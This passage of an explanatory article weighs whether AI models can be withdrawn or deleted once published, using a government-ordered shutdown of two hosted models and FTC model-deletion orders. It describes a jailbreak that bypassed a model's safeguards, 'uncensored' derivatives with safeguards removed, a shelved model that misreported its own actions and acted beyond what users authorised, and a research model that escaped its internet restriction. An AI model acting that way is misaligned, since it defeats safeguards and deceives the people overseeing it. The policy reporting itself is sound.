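# Can AI models be deleted or withdrawn, and is it too late to regulate them?

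## The two claims, and how AI models are stored, copied and run

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that calculate an output from an input, such as a question or a photograph. Models differ mostly in a very large set of numbers, which the developer produces by training and which are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who holds the files can copy, move or erase them. When governments, courts or companies try to take a model away from the public, people tend to make two claims. The first claim is that a model is a file on a machine that somebody owns, so the owner or the law can delete or withdraw it like other digital content. The second claim is that regulation comes too late because developers have already published capable models and people all over the world have copied them.

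The disagreement became a practical matter in Washington in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released a powerful model, Kimi K3, and promised that anyone would be able to download it. Some US officials reportedly wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese models of this kind. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), 179 AI companies wrote to ask the administration not to, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Part of the argument that followed was about whether a ban could work.

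### Weights, and what running them takes

Researchers call the numbers weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which made it the largest model that anyone had yet offered for download, according to *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). At two bytes per number, a common format, its weights fill 5.6 terabytes, more than most home computers can store. A small model with 7 billion parameters fills 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that, among the ten text-generating models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face, a central website for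 sharing models, some were about 400 times the size of others.

The files do nothing until somebody loads the weights into a computer's memory and runs a program that puts the input through all those numbers and produces the answer piece by piece. Engineers call this inference. For all but small models, it requires graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and were originally made for video games.

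Copying a model takes disk space and one download, while running it takes chip time for every answer, for as long as anyone uses it. Moonshot already had the file for its Kimi K3 model, but three days after unveiling it, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

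People run models on their own computers or on servers they rent from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They can also use an inference provider, a business that runs the model for them and charges for the answers.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Developers decide at release how much access to give, and Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Hosted models, such as Midjourney's image generator and Anthropic's Claude, come next. People use them only through the servers of the owner or a licensed company and never receive the model as a file. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on data of their choosing, without giving them the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Most open-weight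 models are not strictly open source, because their developers keep back the training data and code, but only the weights matter for withdrawal.

A company can make a hosted model open-weight, but it cannot reverse the change. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. For those eleven days, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model by closing its own service. After that, other people could keep running Kimi K3 elsewhere even if Moonshot closed its service.

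People commonly download models from a model hub, a website that stores model files, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Hugging Face alone held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A copy of the same file at another address, called a mirror, survives if the hub removes the original. Users also alter the weights and share the result, called a derivative. Many derivatives are useful, such as versions that handle a minority language better. Others are made to remove the model's safeguards, the training or filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report thousands of these "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, and hundreds made from a single OpenAI release, gpt-oss.

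Derivatives make a model harder to recognise. A hub can use hash matching to spot a file it has already removed, by computing a short code from the file's contents and comparing it with a list of known codes. This catches an exact mirror but misses a derivative, which contains different numbers and so produces a different code.

### Withdrawal, recall and deletion

Phrases such as "taken down" and "shut down" blur three acts that leave different things behind.

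| Act | What somebody does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Ends the supply of a model | Copies that people already have, and often the owner's own weights |
| Recall | Gets back or disables copies that others hold | The owner's weights, and any copy the recall missed |
| Deletion | Destroys the weights, in one place or everywhere | After deletion in one place, every copy held elsewhere |

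Withdrawing a hosted model is enough to end public use, since users never had a copy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service this way in June 2026, on a government order. The owner still has the file and can restart the service when it chooses, or once any such order lapses. Deletion goes further, and US regulators already use it as a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission first did so in its 2019 investigation of Cambridge Analytica (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). A carmaker can recall vehicles because it knows roughly whom it sold them to and can ask those buyers to bring them in, but a downloaded model file has no such link back to its publisher.

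### The argument that models stay within reach

Nobody seems to have written this argument out in full. It has five steps.

1. A model is a set of files.
2. The files do nothing until a machine with enough memory loads them.
3. Every such machine has an owner or operator, who lives or trades somewhere and answers to some authority.
4. An owner or operator can erase files and switch machines off, and an authority can order it done.
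5. So every model remains within reach of the people who control the machines, and of the law that governs those people.

The first two steps are true, and so is most of the fourth. The argument is weak where it moves from the fourth step to the conclusion. Each copy has an owner who could erase it, but that does not mean any one person or government can get all the copies erased. Somebody would have to find every copy, have power over every owner, and trust each owner to comply.

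With a hosted model the gap closes, because there is one owner and few copies. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a government worried about a closed model as having a "control lever", because the model runs in one place under one operator, who can restrict or withdraw it. Once a model's weights are published, the government has no equivalent operator to instruct.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, defends a version that doesn't require reaching every copy. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people who want an outlawed model would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that a US ban can reach both. MacCarthy expects the banned model to go underground and become as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as stolen credit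 cards or anything else on the dark web. MacCarthy adds "if not unavailable" in brackets, so the argument is mainly that a ban would make the model unattractive, and only possibly that it would make it unavailable.

It is too strong in one respect, because someone who has suitable hardware and downloaded the weights before the ban, or finds a mirror, needs neither Hugging Face nor Amazon. The number of such people depends a good deal on the model's size. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a home user cannot run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", which disappears once someone with the means runs the model for others.

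### What removal achieves after publication

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the closest thing to a shared scientific position on the matter. The series grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor or government.

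Bengio and colleagues write that once a model's weights are published, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". People may have saved the model to their own disks or uploaded it elsewhere. This also makes flaws harder to fix. The owner of a hosted model can correct a flaw on its servers for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and companies that built products on the old weights inherit their flaws.

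The same passage also says that removal has some effect. Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can take a model off their own pages. Bengio and colleagues say this makes copies difficult for some people to find and is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", although motivated ones can still get the model if a copy exists elsewhere. This effect is generally called friction, meaning added expense, delay or skill needed to get or use something that remains obtainable. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the size of either group and cite a single source for the barrier, so their finding is better evidence that removal helps than of how much it helps.

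Bengio and colleagues also estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year. If so, a capability that its owner can still withdraw today will plausibly be available in downloadable models within about a year, unless somebody stops the release. Stolen weights would be as hard to recall as published ones, and the thief would face none of the commercial or legal pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they thought security at AI companies might not withstand sophisticated attackers.

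### The "too late" objection

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave an early and full statement of the objection. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed government standards for developing and releasing the most capable models. Howard argued that models are "just a bunch of numbers", which people can easily copy and pass to friends for free. He expected people denied access to a powerful model to get it through bribery, blackmail or theft, or to spend about $100 million training their own. He thought limits on computing power would fail too, because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware over the internet to train a model. He concluded that trying to control AI this way was "pointless and ineffective".

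By 2026 the objection had a simpler form, because the models in dispute were already public or about to be. Developers have published capable weights, and the objection is that copies spread faster than any authority can act, so nobody can recall them. Whoever holds a copy can remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version. A ban then restricts only people who obey it, and they are mostly not the people it was meant to stop. So regulation burdens legitimate users without reducing the danger.

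Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, makes nearly all of these arguments in two sentences. He says that the world shares published weights "in minutes", and that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm and therefore a party to the debate, argues in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that "The cat is out of the bag" and that export controls work best on physical goods and concentrated supply chains. John Polonis (2026), in *Banning What Beats Us*, adds a legal obstacle to the practical one. Polonis thinks the closest American precedent for controlling published weights is an earlier fight over source code, in which the government backed down some 30 years ago after a federal court ruled that code is protected speech.

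Some people who support regulation also accept that released models cannot be recalled. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that once weights are out "they cannot be withdrawn", and that banning US businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The statement runs against Anthropic's commercial interest on this point, because the company sells access to hosted models that compete with open ones, and Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. He still asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so he does not conclude that it is too late to regulate.

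Proponents differ widely on how much regulation they consider pointless. Foundation Capital argues against bans on open models. An article in Just Security opposes export controls on these models, calling such controls "porous and ineffective", but recommends deciding how each model should be released according to its risk. The writer Carne Ross goes furthest, arguing in *How Power Works* (2026) that AI is "already massively distributed" and that anyone can download and manipulate most Chinese models, so neither state regulation nor self-regulation by companies will work.

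Peng and Howard also differ on what makes it too late to regulate. Peng's argument is about models that have already been released, so it does not apply to a model its developer has not yet published. Howard's does not depend on publication. If weights always leak and outsiders can always train their own models, controls would have failed even if they had been in force before the first release. Evidence about theft and the cost of training is therefore relevant mainly to Howard's argument.

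### Five things that "regulate" can mean

Both claims are hard to assess until "regulate" is defined more precisely. People in this debate use the word for at least five different aims, and a measure that fails completely at one can do well at another.

1. Erase every copy of a model, so that nobody can run it again. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for published weights. An owner can still do it to a hosted model, provided that no copy has leaked.

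2. Take a model out of ordinary reach. Hubs remove it, or a law forbids distributing it, and determined people may still find a copy. Friction is the whole point here, so the measure of success is how many people give up or never start looking. MacCarthy compares this with laws against guns, pirated works and child abuse images, which governments keep although some people break them.

3. Govern the services that run models. Cloud companies and inference providers would have to refuse certain models, or meet conditions for running them. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes, makes a related point about safety: it turns on "who owns and operates" the server, and the nationality of the model's maker matters less. A rule of this kind does not reach people who run models on their own hardware.

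4. Govern what people do with models. Howard favours this, on the ground that a model does no harm until someone uses it. The law would hold people liable for harmful uses, and would require disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published the slogan version in July 2026: "Regulate conduct, not code". Developers attempt something similar through licences. Özcan and colleagues doubt that these bind very tightly, and point to allegations that Meta's models had found Chinese military uses that the licence forbade.

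5. Govern the next release. Whatever happened to earlier models, a government can still set conditions for those that no one has published yet.

Much of the case against the "too late" objection rests on the fifth aim. David Evan Harris, who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that it was a "misconception" to think it too late to do anything. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he listed uses of the technology that had not yet been released, including realistic real-time deepfakes and automated sextortion, and asked the senators not to let "the ponies who have exited the barn" distract them from the larger animals still inside. His list has aged, but the reasoning still applies to whatever developers have not yet released.

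Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps limiting access to some weights to verified users with approved purposes. China appears to be moving in a similar direction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers may release basic models freely, frontier models undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country.

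Any such scheme has to specify what a new model is compared with. One common approach is to measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This approach favours release once similar models are out, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. There is a separate dispute about whether earlier releases make later safeguards pointless, and the image generator Stable Diffusion is a good test of this.

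Real proposals usually combine several aims. MacCarthy wants safety reviews before release, but thinks they are ineffective unless models that fail are banned, and a ban depends on hubs and cloud companies. MacCarthy says this would still leave offshore facilities and customers that US law cannot easily reach, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks. Amodei's testing plan also depends on cooperation with China, since a dangerous model could come from any country able to train one. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible on AI-assisted biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

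## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: hosted models withdrawn by government order

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and customers worldwide lost access the same evening. Conditions for a withdrawal were nearly ideal because Anthropic was an American company, its customers held no copies of the models, and it complied with the order.

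Anthropic had released both on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are one underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use it to find and repair flaws before attackers do. It released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block the ones that look dangerous.

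### Nine hours on 12 June

The events that led to the withdrawal began at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. The White House then learned of it almost by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was talking to White House officials about something else and mentioned the jailbreak. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day.

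Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that administration officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter reached the company at 5:21pm.

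Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded when he lost access to Fable 5. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a post named after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that he could still use the model at 9:01pm. He also ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply at 9:57pm and, at 9:59pm, an error message recommending an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8.

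The 90-minute deadline applied to an informal demand, which Anthropic let lapse, and not to the binding order. Counted from the 1pm call, it ran out at 2:30pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls. The binding order took effect at once, and Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to carry it out, at least for Willison's account. Dario Amodei spent part of that time arguing with Lutnick by phone after reading the letter, so the technical work may have taken less.

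### How the models came back

The return took much longer and happened in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they proposed changes to Fable 5's safeguards. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and National Security Agency (NSA) judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

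On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed barred until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft followed.

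The public had access to Fable 5 for a little over three days, then lost it for more than 18 days. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and the order did not require it to delete them. Its engineers were improving the safeguards and officials were judging the results, so the model must still have been running for someone.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. The company said it blocked over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, and blocked requests now went to Opus 4.8. It admitted that the classifier would also stop more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users complained the model had become worse. Because Fable 5 is a hosted model, they could not go back to the old version.

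### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not mention a shutdown, and American citizens and lawful permanent residents could in principle have kept using the models.

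Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because the "deemed export" rule in US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore had to exclude a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Lyon. An internet connection shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality, and the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Guessing wrong would have been risky, since Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties.

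Foreign users were even harder to identify among business customers. Companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so one American company's account can carry requests from foreign staff and contractors. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advised clients to look for such hidden connections to Claude even if nobody in the company used it directly.

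When Amodei called Lutnick to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. If that is right, the nationality rule was a way to withdraw the models completely, perhaps because export law gives Commerce no obvious power to close an American service to Americans. In that case, better identity checks would have defeated the order's purpose by keeping the models available to Americans.

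### The legal power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without public rule-making first. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He says the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

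The regulation Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence uses in a specific group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) points out this mismatch and a more basic difficulty. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable 5 user receives answers, not the weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

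Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The answers can therefore carry some of what the weights contain. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes that version.

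Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework plausible on its face. Weights are clearly technology, he wrote, but a control on weights alone would affect only foreign staff who handle them. Some of a model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use was harder to justify. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law fell short.

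One company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the episode settled little about the law. The rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, but a developer that had published its weights for anyone to download would presumably have a stronger claim to the exemption. If so, the power Commerce used would be weakest against openly published models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

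### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic and the government agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard, and that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online after officials asked it to withdraw the model. They disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had refused to fix it.

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said that officials had described the evidence only orally. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic called the method narrow, meaning that it unlocked one behaviour and left the other safeguards in place.

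Anthropic disclosed on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned in its first account. Anthropic had since tried the same tasks on other models, and every one it tested could produce that demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. It had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

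David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had declined when officials asked him to repair the fault or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026). Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged the possibility at launch, saying that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that a source close to the company denied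 it had refused to resolve the matter.

The jailbreak does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use, but an older dispute may. Weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls because Anthropic had let a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China use Mythos. Anthropic ended the company's access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Relations were also bad because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Critics suspected that the order was partly a punishment, but people outside the government cannot easily confirm or rule this out.

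### Similar ability elsewhere

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer and now an executive at the AI security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse course. More than 40 security specialists had signed by that Sunday evening, and the number later passed 100. The letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026). The signatories said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could all do what the jailbreak had unlocked.

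Stamos told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write a "proof of concept", code showing that an attacker could use a flaw. Security teams also write these to understand what they must defend against. He said only the Mythos models could turn such pieces into a complete automated attack. In Hendrix's interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026), he said GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would find flaws and write proofs of concept without a jailbreak, because they had no such filter to get past.

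This argument is strong when applied to the jailbreak but weaker when applied to the underlying model. Stamos himself thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. The government presumably feared that a better jailbreak would follow and unlock all of the model's capabilities. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that did so.

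Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, criticized the order on different grounds. He argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026) that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place", and that the ability in question was spreading. He cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that OpenAI was not far behind Anthropic. In the week of the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, which Lutnick's letter could not restrict. Krikorian grants that the order provided "friction and time" but says that friction is not the same as safety.

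The value of the time gained by the withdrawal depends on how people used it. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (2026) quotes Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard, who expected others to match Fable and Mythos within months, and open-source models to do so slightly later. Competitors catching up on that schedule would not defeat the official's purpose.

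Defenders also lost time. Krikorian says a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. The low number of patches slightly weakens his argument, since a pause in finding new flaws does less harm when maintainers cannot keep up with the old ones.

The shutdown may also have made future shutdowns less effective. Stamos cites Niels Provos, a veteran Google security engineer, who argued that companies will now want an open-weight model in reserve because the US government might shut off an American one overnight. Each customer who does this moves some work to models that the government cannot withdraw by letter. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare (2026) that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most capable AI, but that the United States can still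 regulate AI at home.

### Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

The dispute was mostly about procedure. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Days earlier, Amodei had proposed a power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

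Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which written rule is at issue and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic knew neither. Krikorian asks for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on whether it still holds. He finds it odd that a letter was enough to turn off a model, given the elaborate reviews companies and governments have built for releasing them.

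Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick similar questions on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the ability that caused concern was unique to Anthropic, and whether Commerce had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

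Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI does such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

There is a case for acting quickly when officials think attackers are about to gain a weapon, and an unjustified order against a hosted model can at least be reversed. But the government can also reverse a decision to restore access. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

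Other companies took notice of the withdrawal. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not do so. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models for a government preview before their wider release in July.

Members of Congress then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls* (2026). Anthropic had shown in June that it already had that ability. The requirement would not by itself settle who may order companies to use it, but the European Union has at least written rules on that question.

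### A model stopped before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI chose to stop a model before its release. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what the model had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

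Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had made GPT-6.1 Astra less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks, but also had to prevent that persistence from turning into unauthorised action. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Nobody lost a service they relied on, and OpenAI did not have to work out anyone's nationality. The company can still repair the model or release it later. But the decision depended entirely on OpenAI's judgement. It set the standard and ran the tests, so outsiders can check about as little as they could with Lutnick's letter. A company under more commercial pressure could have reached a different decision on the same results.

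Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also left its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in use. OpenAI had announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

Models can also be active before they are released. On 20 September a different OpenAI research model, still in training and supposedly cut off from the internet, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

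## Orders to destroy trained models: the US Federal Trade Commission cases

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 throughout the June 2026 shutdown, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several other companies destroy models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion. It requires companies to delete products they built on data they should not have used, according to CyberScoop.

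In 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes that earlier orders let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data used to build them. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, justified the change by saying that the FTC routinely makes companies give up money they earned by deceiving customers, and that it could apply the same principle to companies that misuse people's data.

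There is also a technical reason for destroying the whole model. Data is so hard to remove after training that a regulator who wants a company to lose the benefit of tainted data has little choice but to target the model itself. Pastis (2023), in *A.I.'s un-learning problem*, reports that James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University, had trained a model on health records from the UK Biobank when the Biobank told him that some participants had withdrawn. Zou found it nearly impossible to remove their data from the trained model. He and his collaborators later found a way to do this for some simple models, but not for the kind behind today's chatbots. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Pastis that the only way to remove part of the data after training was to retrain from scratch.

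### Everalbum

The Californian company Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had promised not to apply face recognition to people's photos unless they switched the feature on, but gave that choice only to users in certain places, including Illinois and Texas. The company also allegedly kept the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, according to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021). Everalbum used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it marketed to businesses, police forces and the military, according to Sorenson in a Harvard law journal's digest. It agreed to settle in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

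The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum three things to destroy.

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings (sets of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly agreed to them | 90 days |
| All models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users | 90 days |

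The third item is very broad. Biometric information includes ordinary pictures of identifiable people, and the words "in part" mean that Everalbum would have to delete even a model trained mostly on lawful images if some of Ever's photos had also been used. Everalbum could train new models, but only with photos from people whom it had told about the purpose and who had expressly agreed.

For each item, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted or destroyed it. The company could keep material that another law, a court or a government agency required it to preserve, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. In that case it had to describe what it was keeping and why, delete the material within 30 days after the requirement ended, and swear a further statement.

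The order runs for at least 20 years and binds whoever takes over the business. Everalbum had to report on its compliance after one year and, for ten years, create records showing that it complied. FTC staff could demand documents at ten days' notice, interview any employee who agreed to talk, and pose as customers. The order does not provide for an FTC engineer to search the company's machines, so the FTC relies first on a sworn statement, although it kept its ordinary powers to compel evidence.

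### Kurbo and Rite Aid

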